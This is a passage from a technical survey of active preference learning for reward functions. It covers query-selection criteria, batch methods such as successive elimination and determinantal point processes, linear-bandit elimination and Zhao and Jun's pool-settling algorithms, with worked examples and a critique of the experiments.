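Candidates that produce the same behaviour in one situation may not do so in another. If someone moves the laptop, the coffee robot's three paths have different features, and the candidates between 14.9° and 45° may no longer give the same best path. Wilde and colleagues tested this by drawing 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated drivers and moving the other car. An estimate's loss in the original situation correlated strongly with its loss in the new ones (0.92), while the error in its weights correlated only weakly (0.28), though estimates with almost exact weights did well in every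 situation. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted the loss in new situations. Its features describe particular areas, so learning a good route between two places reveals little about the areas on other routes.

### Choosing what the reward has to get right

Finding the best behaviour for every candidate can be very slow, which limits the use of maximum regret. Ellis and colleagues propose a criterion that doesn't require it. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two candidates are in the respects that matter. The system then chooses the comparison after which two candidates drawn at random from the posterior will be most similar on average. This amounts to maximising

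Σ E[p(I | w) · p(I | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[p(I | w)]

where the sum runs over the two answers and each E averages over the distribution before the answer. The system can therefore score every comparison with one set of sampled candidates, and doesn't need to draw a new set for each possible answer.

In the three-path example, let f be 1 if two candidates choose the same path and 0 otherwise, and assume error-free answers. Before any question, two random candidates choose the same path with probability 39%. A cut at 45° would raise this to 56%, and a cut at 60° would raise it to 75%. The cut at 60° does better, despite splitting the candidates 67 to 33, because the best path changes there. The robot can stop after one question if the angle is above 60°; otherwise, a second cut at 14.9° determines the best path.

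Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. The first measures whether two rewards predict the same answers on a chosen set of comparisons. The second compares the probabilities that two rewards assign to a chosen set of behaviours. The third, EPIC distance, ignores differences between rewards that can't affect which behaviour is best. Information gain is also a special case of the criterion, in which the logarithm of a candidate's posterior probability replaces f.

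The chosen comparisons or behaviours can come from the setting where the robot will work instead of the one where it asks its questions. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the learned reward then had to work for a different model of arm. In another, the system asked about the quality of comments in a veterinary forum and then had to judge comments in a philosophy forum. The new criterion beat information gain in both experiments and in a synthetic one, by up to 85%. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the experiments scored each method on the measures that the new criterion optimises. But the versions based on answers and on behaviours also beat information gain on each other's measure, which is better evidence. The answers again came from simulated users, whose choices agreed with their true rewards about 95% of the time,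 and the results don't include maximum regret.

The choice of f determines when the system can stop, because further questions bring no benefit once all plausible candidates are equivalent under f. For example, if f covers only predictions on a fixed pool of comparisons, the system can stop when the plausible candidates agree on every comparison in the pool. If a designer leaves an important situation out of f, the system may therefore stop too early.

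### Learning a reward that is right everywhere

In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) set the stricter goal of finding a reward that remains accurate if the task changes. They call a reward *compatible* if it reproduces the person's answer probabilities for every possible pair of behaviours. In their setting, a behaviour is a sequence of H steps, each combining one of S situations with one of A actions. Each combination has its own unknown reward at each step, and each of these HSA rewards is a separate weight in the terms used so far.

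Even with error-free answers, the system has to rank all SA combinations at each of the H steps. It needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 questions in the worst case if it fixes them in advance, but using earlier answers reduces the minimum to the order of HSA·log₂(SA), as in sorting a list. With one step and 50 combinations, the minimum drops from 1,225 comparisons to about 215.

Drago and colleagues also prove that stopping early can cause a large error in the estimated reward. If the system leaves out one necessary comparison, it may rank two neighbouring combinations in the wrong order. Error-free comparisons don't measure the size of a difference, so a reward with the wrong order can put the two very far apart. They state that the resulting error can equal the full range of possible rewards. However, they define error as the distance to the nearest compatible reward, so the maximum appears to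 be half the range, which is still large. The error may not affect the robot's behaviour if neither combination is part of anything it would do, and this is the main difference between identifying the reward and identifying the best behaviour.

With Bradley–Terry answers, a compatible reward must also have the right differences, which the system can estimate by repeating questions. If the person prefers the first behaviour with probability p, the difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)). Differences add up, so the system doesn't need to compare every pair. It can use a *chain*, comparing the first combination with the second, the second with the third and so on, which recovers all the differences with SA − 1 comparisons per step.

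The most efficient chain uses comparisons that the person finds hard. Estimating a difference in reward with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 answers if the two options are nearly tied. It takes about 10,100 answers if the person chooses one option 99% of the time, because the few exceptions contain nearly all the information about the size of the difference. The best chain therefore links each combination to the next one in order of reward.

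Since the system doesn't know this order at the start, Drago and colleagues look for a good chain with *λ-Successive Query Elimination*, which takes its elimination rule from Even-Dar and colleagues. The arms are comparisons here, and each round works as follows:

1. Ask every surviving comparison once.
2. Compute upper and lower confidence bounds on p(1 − p) for each comparison. This quantity is ¼ for a tie and close to 0 for a one-sided comparison. A chain's score is its lowest value.
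3. Find the chain with the highest score according to the lower bounds.
4. For each comparison outside that chain, find the best chain that includes it, this time using the upper bounds. Discard the comparison if this chain still scores lower than the one from step 3.
5. Stop when only one chain is left, or when the best score under the upper bounds is at most 1 + λ times the best score under the lower bounds.

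With λ = 0, the algorithm continues until it finds the best chain, which can take arbitrarily long if another chain is almost as good. With a positive λ, the algorithm avoids this by accepting a chain that is nearly the best.

The algorithm needs far more answers than one person could give. With one step, only four combinations and δ = 0.05, the confidence bounds are so wide that it can't discard anything in its first 133 rounds, which already take 798 answers. The bound on the number of answers needed to learn the whole reward grows with the fourth power of SA.

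The preference for near-ties seems to contradict *Asking Easy Questions*, and Drago and colleagues suggest that it may reveal a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. The two papers also allow different questions. Drago and colleagues compare behaviours that differ in a single combination, so the size of each trade is fixed and only a small difference in reward can produce a near-tie. The coffee robot can offer the same trade in different amounts. A larger trade magnifies the difference in reward, which makes that difference easier to measure until the answers become almost certain. The most informative amount for learning what one unit of a trade is worth to the person is the one at which she would answer wrongly about 8% of the time.

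## How are several questions chosen at once?

When a system picks each comparison only after seeing the previous answer, the person has to wait while it draws new sample weights and searches for the best pair of behaviours. This took 79 seconds per question in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving task and 189 seconds in a simulated swimming task. With batches, the system does this work once for a whole group of questions. Several people can also answer parts of a batch at the same time, though this only helps if they want the same thing.

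The drawback is that no question in a batch can build on the answer to another. In the coffee example with error-free answers, ten questions asked one after another can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 ranges of angles, while ten cuts fixed in advance divide the angles into at most 11. The loss is smaller with more features, since ten cuts through a space of four weights can produce up to 260 pieces. A batch comes near these limits only if its cuts are well spread out, but the individually best questions tend to be nearly identical.

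### Eliminating questions from a pool

Bıyık and Sadigh avoid near-copies by thinning a list of questions, the procedure that they call successive elimination. Unlike the bandit algorithm of the same name, it has no confidence bounds. To choose a batch of b = 10 questions, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500,000 random pairs of behaviours and compute the feature difference ψ of each. The system does this only once.
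2. Score every comparison by the volume it would remove, using 1,000 sampled weights, and keep the 200 with the highest scores.
3. Find the two remaining comparisons whose feature differences are closest together, and drop the one with the lower score.
4. Repeat step 3 until b comparisons are left.

The person answers all ten questions, the system updates its distribution over the weights, and the next batch starts at step 2. Scoring every possible batch would mean checking about 2 × 10^16 combinations of ten questions out of 200.

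For example, we can reduce five questions for the coffee robot to three. The candidates again have a length of five and are spread evenly from 0° to 90°. The score is information gain, which works as well as volume removal in step 3.

| Question | Feature difference ψ | Cut at | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −2) | 45° | 0.78 bits |
| B | (1.8, −2) | 42.0° | 0.77 bits |
| C | (2, −1.7) | 49.6° | 0.76 bits |
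| D | (1.1, −2) | 28.8° | 0.64 bits |
| E | (2, −0.9) | 65.8° | 0.57 bits |

A and B are the closest pair, at a distance of 0.2, so the algorithm removes B, which has the lower score. A and C are then the closest pair, at 0.3, and the algorithm removes C. This leaves A, D and E.

Choosing the three highest-scoring questions would have given A, B and C, whose cuts all lie within eight degrees of each other. If the answers contain no errors, question A alone leaves a range 45° wide. Adding B and C narrows it only to 38° on average, while adding D and E narrows it to 23°. Asking three questions one at a time would narrow it to 11°.

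Near-identical questions are less wasteful when answers can be wrong, because they then act as repeats of one question. Successive elimination does not account for this.

A second weakness of the distance in step 3 is that it depends on the order in which the two paths are shown. Reversing the order turns ψ = (2, −2) into (−2, 2). The question is the same, but the two feature differences are 5.7 apart, so the procedure would treat them as very different and could keep both. The pseudocode in Bıyık (2022), *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, does not prevent this. A designer could fix it by measuring the distance from ψ to both the other question's feature difference and its negative, then using the smaller of the two.

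Bıyık and Sadigh compare successive elimination with three simpler ways of choosing from the pool of 200:

- *Greedy selection* takes the b highest scores and ignores similarity.
- *Medoid selection* groups the pool into b clusters and takes the most central question of each.
- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same, but uses only the questions on the outer edge of the pool.

### A guarantee that counts one question per batch

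Bıyık and Sadigh prove that successive elimination, if allowed b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best one-at-a-time strategy, removes at least a share 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would remove. Step 3 drops a question only if its neighbour has a higher score, so the question with the highest score in the whole pool always stays in the batch. An earlier result by Sadigh and colleagues implies that asking only this question in each round would reach the share 1 − ε after ln(1/ε) times as many rounds. The proof counts the other b − 1 questions in each round as removing nothing, which gives the extra factor of b.

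For batches of ten and a share of 90%, the factor is 23, so if the best strategy needed 20 questions, the theorem's upper bound would be about 460. The bound gets looser as batches get larger, and it would hold even if every question in a batch except the top one were blank. Greedy selection has the same guarantee because it also keeps the top question, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a diverse batch.

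The proof also ignores three sources of error: the list stands in for all possible behaviours, the 1,000 samples stand in for the distribution of weights, and the system uses a simplified formula for the person's errors. The third matters because the theorem is stated for the logistic formula. As the previous section showed, two identical behaviours score highest on volume removed under that formula, so a system could satisfy the guarantee without learning anything.

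### The experiments of 2018

The case for the method thus rests on experiments. Bıyık and Sadigh measured the average computing time per question with batches of ten:

| Task | One at a time | Successive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 s | 5.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 s | 4.1 s |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Swimmer | 188.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Tossing | 149.3 s | 3.9 s |

Choosing 150 questions for the tossing task takes six hours one at a time and ten minutes in batches. Batching accounts for only part of this difference, because the one-at-a-time method constructed each question from scratch while the batch methods picked from a list. A batch of ten took about 39 seconds in the tossing task, and most of that work would be the same for a single question, so choosing single questions from the list would take perhaps 39 seconds each. On this estimate, batching made the system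 ten times faster, and using a list made it about four times faster. In the driving task, the list accounts for a factor of only 1.4. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison may be biased, but argue that choosing single questions would be slow even with a list.

In an artificial task where the system can produce any combination of features directly, one-at-a-time questioning learned most per question. Among the batch methods, successive elimination came first, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. The first three all significantly beat greedy selection, and successive elimination significantly beat medoids (p < 0.05). The remaining differences, including the one between successive elimination and boundary medoids, were not significant at that level. The tests pooled results from nine points along each of ten runs. Results from the same run are not independent,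 so the true p-values are probably higher.

The simulated users made mistakes only in this task. In the other five they answered without error, which is when diverse questions have the greatest advantage over near-copies. Even so, successive elimination clearly led only in the Mountain Car and tossing tasks, and the batch methods were hard to tell apart in the others. Asking one question at a time did poorly in the Lunar Lander and tossing tasks, probably because the search for the best question got stuck.

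The ten people whose driving preferences the first section described each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing a ball into one of two baskets. About 70 answers were enough to learn safe and sensible driving, and about 100 to learn reasonable tossing. The learned weights reflected differences between people. Three of them preferred the nearer basket, and some of those who preferred the farther one would rather see a long throw miss than land in the wrong basket, because a miss at least counted as an attempt. Others didn't know how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, so their weights stayed uncertain. Successive elimination chose all the questions, so the study shows that the method is usable with real people but not that it is better than other methods.

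### Determinantal point processes

Bıyık and Sadigh already suggested a possible successor. A *determinantal point process* (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets that favours subsets whose members differ from each other. In Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, each question i has a score q_i, and the similarity of two questions is

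S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / (2σ²))

This is 1 for identical feature differences and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. The entries L_ij = q_i^γ · S_ij · q_j^γ form a matrix, and the probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to its questions. For two questions and γ = 1, the determinant is

q_i² · q_j² · (1 − S_ij²)

The determinant gives one value for the whole batch, whereas successive elimination compares only two questions at a time. The determinant increases with the questions' scores and decreases with their similarity, falling to zero if two questions are identical. A larger γ gives more importance to the scores.

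Finding the most probable batch exactly is too hard, so the system starts with the highest-scoring question and keeps adding the question that makes the determinant largest. In the coffee example, it starts with A. With σ = 0.5, adding B multiplies the determinant by 0.09, C by 0.17, D by 0.39 and E by 0.32. The system adds D and then E, which gives the same three questions as successive elimination. The paper also introduces a slower search with a better guarantee. In random tests with batches of 20, it did at least as well as the simple search 97% of the time, but the system uses the simple search because it is faster.

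The best value of γ differed between tasks in the 2019 experiments, though γ had little effect. In the driving task the best value was 0, so the scores had no effect once the pool of 200 was fixed. Bıyık considers the need to tune γ a drawback of the method, along with its computing time.

The journal version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, fixes γ at 1 and scores questions by information gain. It tested every method on 100 random rewards in each of five tasks, with 60 questions per run, or 90 for Lunar Lander. The DPP method learned significantly faster than all others in four tasks (p < 0.005). Successive elimination came first in Lunar Lander and second overall. In four of the five tasks, it also beat a general-purpose search for the best batch, which was given the same computing time as the slowest batch method. All batch methods took about 3 to 4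 seconds per question, while choosing questions one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per question, so the DPP's computing time hardly matters for batches of this size.

These results are stronger than those of 2018, because each test compares 100 separate rewards. But every simulated user answered without error, and the only study with people is the one from 2018, which used successive elimination. Only one of the five tasks, Lunar Lander, has more than four features, so it is unclear whether the DPP method would still perform best in larger problems.

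Both versions use a fixed batch size and propose varying it in future work. The system learns most from early answers, so it could start with small batches and enlarge them later.

### Batches in 2025 and 2026

Choosing questions in batches is now common in the training of language models, where labels arrive too slowly to wait for each one. Much of this work uses *optimal experimental design*, a method from statistics. A *D-optimal* design chooses the batch with the largest determinant of

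Σ p(1 − p) · ψψᵀ

where p is the predicted probability of one of the two answers and ψψᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of ψ. The sum is large for comparisons with a large feature difference and an uncertain answer, which Liu and colleagues describe as the informative ones. The determinant is large only if the feature differences also point in different directions. Since ψψᵀ is the same for ψ and −ψ, this criterion recognises mirror-image questions as copies, unlike the distance in successive elimination.

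Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply optimal design to batches of behaviours that people can compare in parallel. They give guarantees on the quality of the learned behaviour, which are more useful than a bound on the volume removed. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives an example with two features and 200 comparisons per round. Choosing the comparisons with the most uncertain answers produced mostly pairs with nearly equal rewards, while the design-based method spread its comparisons out.

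Spreading questions out helps most at the beginning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* tested batches of 50 on a public collection of human judgements about chatbot responses. A D-optimal design that didn't use the answers did well early but then improved little. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons started slowly and eventually came close to the paper's own method, which was best throughout. Each comparison has one fixed label, so the test can't show whether repeating a question would have helped.

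Careful selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random choice for the same number of labels, when a language model learns directly from comparisons of its own responses, and finds that random choice is hard to beat. One possible reason is that a strong model's current responses already form a rich and relevant pool, so a random sample contains few useless questions. In the coffee example, by contrast, most random questions soon became useless.

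Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, return to constructing questions, which Bıyık and Sadigh had abandoned as too slow. They regard scoring a large pool as the bottleneck, so they search directly for the most informative comparison. They also assume that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they have almost nothing in common. If so, the large trades that are easy under the Bradley–Terry model may not be easy for people.

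## When is a comparison settled and no longer worth asking?

A comparison is *settled* when all the remaining candidate weights give w·ψ the same sign. Discarding weights can therefore settle comparisons that the system never asked. In the original coffee example, suppose the pool holds 89 comparisons with cuts at every whole degree from 1° to 89°. After two error-free answers, the true angle lies between 22.5° and 45°, and only the 22 comparisons with cuts inside that range are still open. The other 67 are settled, although the system asked only one of them.

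When answers can be wrong, a confidence set replaces the surviving set. The weights in it give a range of values for w·ψ, which extends a distance D(ψ), the *width*, on either side of the estimate ŵ·ψ. The comparison is settled once |ŵ·ψ| is larger than D(ψ), because the range then excludes zero. The size of the difference may still be very uncertain. If w·ψ could be anything from 0.5 to 3.5, the person chooses the first behaviour with a probability between 62% and 97%, but she prefers it at every value in that range.

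A settled comparison can still be worth asking, because its answer also gives information about weights that determine other comparisons. Methods for using this indirect information come from research on linear bandits.

### Elimination in linear bandits

In the linear bandits mentioned earlier, each arm is an option with features x and an average payoff of w·x. The learner estimates w from noisy payoffs to find the best option. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) describes this problem geometrically. The weights under which a given option is best form a cone, which is an intersection of half-spaces like those in the first section. Together the cones fill the space of weights, and the learner can stop once its confidence set fits inside one of them.

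The error of the estimate in a direction y is proportional to √(yᵀA⁻¹y), where A is the sum of xxᵀ over all samples. A depends only on which options the learner samples, not on the payoffs, so the learner can plan the samples in advance. The D-optimal design from the previous section minimises the volume of the confidence set. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest variance of any option's estimated payoff. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that for linear models both criteria lead to the same proportions of samples. Soare and colleagues study a third criterion, *XY-allocation*, which minimises the largest variance of the estimated difference in payoff between any two options, since these differences determine which option is best.

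One test problem shows how much sampling an obviously inferior option can help. The true weights are 2 for the first feature and 0 for all others. The best option has only the first feature, and its closest rival is tilted 0.01 radians towards the second. Their payoffs differ by 0.0001. The rival would be better only if the second weight were above 0.01, and the quickest way to check is to sample an option that has only the second feature, although its payoff is zero. Sampling the two leading options instead, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would, takes about 40,000 times as many samples for the same precision.

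The learner can't know at the start which directions will matter, so it has to adapt as it samples. But if each sample may depend on earlier payoffs, the standard confidence interval is wider by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of weights. The learner then needs about d times as many samples, which cancels the benefit of adapting. Soare and colleagues avoid this by working in phases. The sampling plan is fixed within each phase, and the learner discards options using only that phase's payoffs. The next plan concentrates on the differences between the remaining options, though it may still sample discarded ones. In simulations with two to ten features, this method needed hardly more samples as features were added, like an ideal strategy that knows the true weights. Fixed G-optimal and XY plans kept needing more, and a version that adapted after every sample was no better than the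 fixed plans.

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the options the learner can sample and the options it has to choose between. In its example, a bartender lets a guest taste affordable whiskies to recommend an expensive one. In round t, the algorithm takes enough samples to estimate every difference between surviving options to within 1/2^(t+2), and discards any option that trails another by more than this. The permitted error halves each round, so each round takes about four times as many samples as the one before unless the discarded options have made the problem easier.

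The total number of samples matches a proven lower limit up to logarithmic factors. Fiez and colleagues also show that for some problems, any plan fixed in advance needs on the order of d/γ samples, where γ can be arbitrarily small, while a plan suited to the true weights needs only about d + 1/γ. The fixed plan has to be precise in all d directions because it is chosen before anyone knows which one matters.

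*Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020) extends this algorithm to yes-or-no payoffs whose probabilities follow a logistic function, as the probabilities of answers do under the Bradley–Terry model.

### Settling every comparison in a pool

Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun adapt the method to reward learning in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Each arm is a comparison between two language model responses to the same prompt. Every feature difference has length at most one, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights w*. The learned weights only have to give the right sign for every comparison in a fixed pool, with probability at least 1 − δ.

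Their confidence interval comes from *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model*:

D(ψ) = 2.4 · √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ) · √(ln(2(2 + m)/δ))

Here m is the number of different comparisons asked, and H is the sum of p(1 − p)·ψψᵀ over all answers, the same matrix as in D-optimal design. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic function. The interval is valid only if the system chose its questions without using the answers and already has a minimum amount of data in every direction it asked about.

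If w* were known, the best plan would ask the comparisons in the proportions λ that minimise

max √(ψᵀH(λ)⁻¹ψ) / |w*·ψ|

where the maximum runs over the pool and H(λ) is the value of H per answer under these proportions. The numerator is the uncertainty about a comparison. The denominator is its *margin*, which is how much uncertainty it can tolerate before the sign is in doubt. A comparison with a margin of 2 can have an interval twenty times as wide as one with a margin of 0.1. A G-optimal design has no such denominator and tries to make all intervals equally narrow.

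Since the margins are unknown, the algorithm approaches this plan in rounds:

1. Warm up by asking comparisons according to a G-optimal design, and compute a first estimate of the weights. All comparisons in the pool start out *active*.
2. In round ℓ, set ε_ℓ = 1/2^(ℓ−1). Use the previous estimate to find the proportions that make the intervals of the active comparisons as narrow as possible, while keeping enough data in every direction. The questions may come from the whole pool, including comparisons that are no longer active.
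3. Ask enough questions in these proportions to bring the width for every active comparison down to at most ε_ℓ.
4. Estimate the weights from this round's answers alone, and drop every active comparison whose estimated margin is larger than ε_ℓ.
5. If any comparisons are still active, start the next round.
6. At the end, ask all the questions from the main rounds a second time, and fit the final weights to the new answers.

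Dropping a comparison in step 4 is safe because the estimate of w·ψ is off by at most ε_ℓ, so an estimate more than ε_ℓ from zero must have the right sign. By the same bound, a comparison with a true margin above 2ε_ℓ has an estimated margin above ε_ℓ, so step 4 drops it by round ℓ. If the smallest margin in the pool is 0.1, all comparisons are settled after at most six rounds.

Step 6 includes a second round of labelling because the final weights have to be right for the whole pool. The interval doesn't hold for all the earlier answers combined, since some of them influenced which questions came later. The second round repeats the same questions, but its answers had no influence on which questions were chosen. This doubles the number of answers after the warm-up. Zhao and Jun point out that algorithms for finding a single best arm don't need these extra answers.

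It seems possible to avoid the second pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, the main rounds already find the right sign for every comparison in the pool. Each sign restricts the weights to a half-space, so a linear program, like the one in EARS, could find weights that give the right sign for all of them. However, as in the first section, a single wrong sign would exclude the true weights for good. Fitting the weights to fresh answers could still correct such a mistake.

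### How many answers the pool needs

The main term in Zhao and Jun's bound on the number of answers is a logarithmic factor times

ρ* = min max ψᵀH(λ)⁻¹ψ / (w*·ψ)²

where the minimum is over all proportions λ and the maximum over the pool. This is the square of the ideal criterion above, so ρ* measures how hard this particular pool is for this particular person. Such a bound is called *instance-dependent*. A *worst-case* bound gives the same number for every problem with d weights, even if nearly all the comparisons are easy.

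No method can do much better than ρ*. To be sure of all the signs, a method must be able to tell w* apart from any other weights that get at least one sign wrong. The hardest alternatives change w* just enough to reverse one comparison, so the answers are almost equally likely under both. From this, Zhao and Jun derive a minimum expected number of answers:

8κ · ρ* · ln(1/(2.4δ))

Here κ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest logit, where a *logit* is the value of w*·ψ. If no logit is larger than 1, 8κ is about 1.6, and the upper and lower bounds differ only by constant and logarithmic factors, apart from the extra terms below. With logits up to 5, 1/κ is about 150 and 8κ falls to 0.05, so the gap between the bounds is much wider.

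The upper bound also has terms for the warm-up and for the minimum amount of data in each direction. These terms grow with the square of the number of weights, and the lower bound has no similar terms. The designer has to know the smallest slope in the pool before asking any questions, because it determines the length of the warm-up. An estimate that is too high makes the warm-up too short for the guarantee to hold, while a cautious estimate makes the warm-up very long.

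### Asking where the most doubt remains

Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule that needs neither a warm-up of fixed length nor an optimal design. After every answer, it computes the *remaining uncertainty* of each comparison:

D(ψ) − |ŵ·ψ|

This is how far the interval still has to shrink before it no longer contains zero. The rule asks the comparison for which this is largest. For example, suppose three comparisons are left:

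| Comparison | Estimate of w·ψ | Width D | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

A rule that picks the widest interval would choose comparison A, which is already settled. *Uncertainty sampling*, which picks the estimate closest to zero, would choose C. The greedy rule chooses B, whose interval has the most left to shrink.

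Zhao and Jun show the greedy rule's advantage over choosing the widest interval in a simple case with d comparisons, each of which measures a single weight. All weights are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. Choosing the widest interval spreads the answers almost evenly, so every comparison gets about as many as the last one, a near-tie, requires, and the total is on the order of d/ε². The greedy rule stops asking about a comparison once it is settled, so the total falls to the order of d + 1/ε². For ten comparisons and ε = 0.1, these rates give 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

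In this case ρ* can be computed exactly. It is 447, and the best plan spends about 90% of its answers on the near-tie. With the constants from the proofs and δ = 0.05, the numbers are much larger:

| Method | Answers |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | 1,900 |
| Greedy rule | 64,000 |
| Widest interval first | 710,000 |
| Elimination in rounds, warm-up only | 1.9 million |

The figure for the greedy rule is too favourable, because the proof leaves out the minimum amount of data that the interval requires. Including it would raise the greedy total to about 126,000 and leave the total for the widest interval unchanged, reducing the advantage from a factor of eleven to less than six. The greedy rule also uses earlier answers to choose questions, which the interval doesn't allow. A bandit-style radius could probably fix this here, since no comparison affects the estimate for another. In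 general, though, the greedy rule has no guarantee, and the algorithm that has one would need far too many answers. If the largest logit were 5 instead of 1, its warm-up would take about 57 million answers.

The rule that picks the widest interval is Zhao and Jun's version of a method that Das and colleagues introduced in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Das and colleagues actively choose both responses in a pair. They argue that pairing a carefully chosen response with a random one wastes answers, because annotators will almost always prefer the carefully chosen one. They measure success by the *suboptimality gap*, the reward lost on the worst prompt when the learned model picks the response.

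Their guarantee on this gap is worst-case. Zhao and Jun say that such guarantees typically shrink like d/√T, where T is the number of answers, and so don't improve when a pool is easy. Das and colleagues did improve how the bound depends on the flatness of the logistic function, so that it grows with the square root of a flatness term instead of in proportion to it. If we take this term to be 1/κ, which is 150 for logits up to 5, the number of answers needed for a given gap contains a factor of 150 instead of 22,500.

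Zhao and Jun object that the suboptimality gap only covers the best response. A model that picks the best of three responses has a gap of zero even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order, and the order matters when developers use the reward to train a language model. Their objection is fair, but trying to get every sign right can also waste comparisons. An exact tie makes ρ* infinite, so they have to assume there are none. Even a near-tie can account for most of the comparisons needed. If the smallest weight in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, ρ* would rise from 447 to about 4 million, though confusing two responses that differ by 0.001 does almost no harm. A designer can avoid this by ending the main rounds at a chosen ε_ℓ, which leaves open only comparisons with margins of at most 2ε_ℓ, the same compromise a bandit learner makes when it accepts an ε-optimal arm.

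### Experiments

Zhao and Jun compare their methods with five others: random choice, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design, the widest-interval rule and *selective sampling*, which goes through the pool in random order and asks the first comparison whose lower confidence bound falls below a threshold. Their tests with human judgements used Anthropic's public collection of preferences about helpful and harmless chatbot responses. A small language model, Gemma 2, turned each response into a list of numbers. They kept the model's parameters fixed and learned only the weights on these numbers, so the reward was a weighted sum of fixed features, as the theory requires.

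In the first test, described in the previous section, the greedy rule predicted held-out human preferences better than the other methods throughout. An earlier version of the paper included two other collections. On one of them, Nectar, uncertainty sampling did about as well as the greedy rule in the later stages.

The second test checked whether the learned rewards are useful for choosing responses. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each method selected the response with the highest reward under its learned weights. Two large reward models then scored the selected responses. The greedy rule's improvement over another method was the difference between their average scores, divided by that method's gain over a random pick. For example, if random picks averaged 1.0, the other method 2.0 and the greedy rule 2.1, the improvement would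 be 10%.

The results favoured the greedy rule over all five methods, for both judges and at three different numbers of labels. The improvement was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The judges were trained models, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

Only the third test ran the elimination algorithm, using simulated answers. The pool had 100 comparisons and 15 weights. Sixty of the comparisons were easy, with margins between 0.61 and 1 and feature differences that pointed in many directions. The other forty had short feature differences that, apart from their component along the true weights, all lay along a single direction. Their margins were about 0.045 to 0.09, at which a person answers correctly only 51% to 52% of the time.

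The version Zhao and Jun ran differs from the one they analysed. It uses only 75 answers for the warm-up, multiplies ε by 0.7 instead of halving it, estimates the weights from all the answers so far, and has no second round of labelling. These changes make it practical, but the proof no longer applies.

After 10,048 answers and again after 20,000, this version had settled more of the pool than any of the other five methods. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest. It kept selecting the hard comparisons, which all measure nearly the same direction, so the answers gave little information about other directions. Many easy comparisons therefore still had wide intervals, although their large margins should have made them the first to be settled. The linear bandit example showed the reverse case, where sampling an option that looked unimportant settled a close comparison.

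Zhao and Jun counted a comparison as settled when its estimated margin exceeded an approximate width. This count leaves out signs that a method estimated correctly but with too small a margin, and uncertainty sampling may have had many of these. The criterion also favors the elimination algorithm, which is designed to meet a similar one.

In simulations, the true reward is a weighted sum of the features by construction, but human preferences about chatbot responses are unlikely to be an exact weighted sum of Gemma's numbers. If the features leave out something that matters to the person, the intervals still shrink, but around the wrong values. Because the system settles most comparisons partly or entirely from answers to other comparisons, it can then settle one with the wrong sign without ever having asked it. The greedy rule makes this error harder to notice because it doesn't select a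 settled comparison while others are still open. A designer could reserve some questions for randomly chosen settled comparisons and check how often the person disagrees with the system.

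## Can candidates be eliminated when the reward is a neural network?

A neural network can learn its own features from raw measurements, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, instead of relying on a fixed list. A candidate is then one setting of all the network's parameters, written θ, and the reward of a behaviour is the sum of the network's outputs at every moment. An error-free answer still rules out every θ that predicts the opposite answer, but finding out which candidates are left is much harder.

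### Why half-spaces and volumes no longer help

The smallest possible network multiplies one feature by u and then by v. If the person prefers more of the feature, the settings where u·v is positive survive. The settings (3, 1) and (−1, −3) both survive, but the point halfway between them, (1, −1), predicts the wrong preference. The surviving set is therefore in two separate pieces. An intersection of half-spaces is always a single piece that contains every point between any two of its members, and linear programs like the one in EARS depend on this property.

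Volume is also no longer a meaningful measure of the remaining candidates. Xie and colleagues use networks with three hidden layers of 256 units, which gives about 134,000 parameters in their simplest task. Reordering the units of a layer together with their connections changes θ but not the reward, and 256 units can be ordered in more than 10^506 ways. A large region of parameters can therefore represent a single reward. Xie and colleagues also start from the set of all possible parameters, which has infinite volume, so no cut can remove half of it.

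The threshold rule fails for a different reason. Its threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and a large network can fit almost any set of answers, including false ones. If the network can produce all 2^n patterns of answers to n comparisons, the formula for a 20% error rate gives a threshold of about n/2. Some candidate would then fit every answer, so the rule would discard only those that mispredict more than half of the answers. Most candidates that predict at random would stay.

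### Cutting by votes

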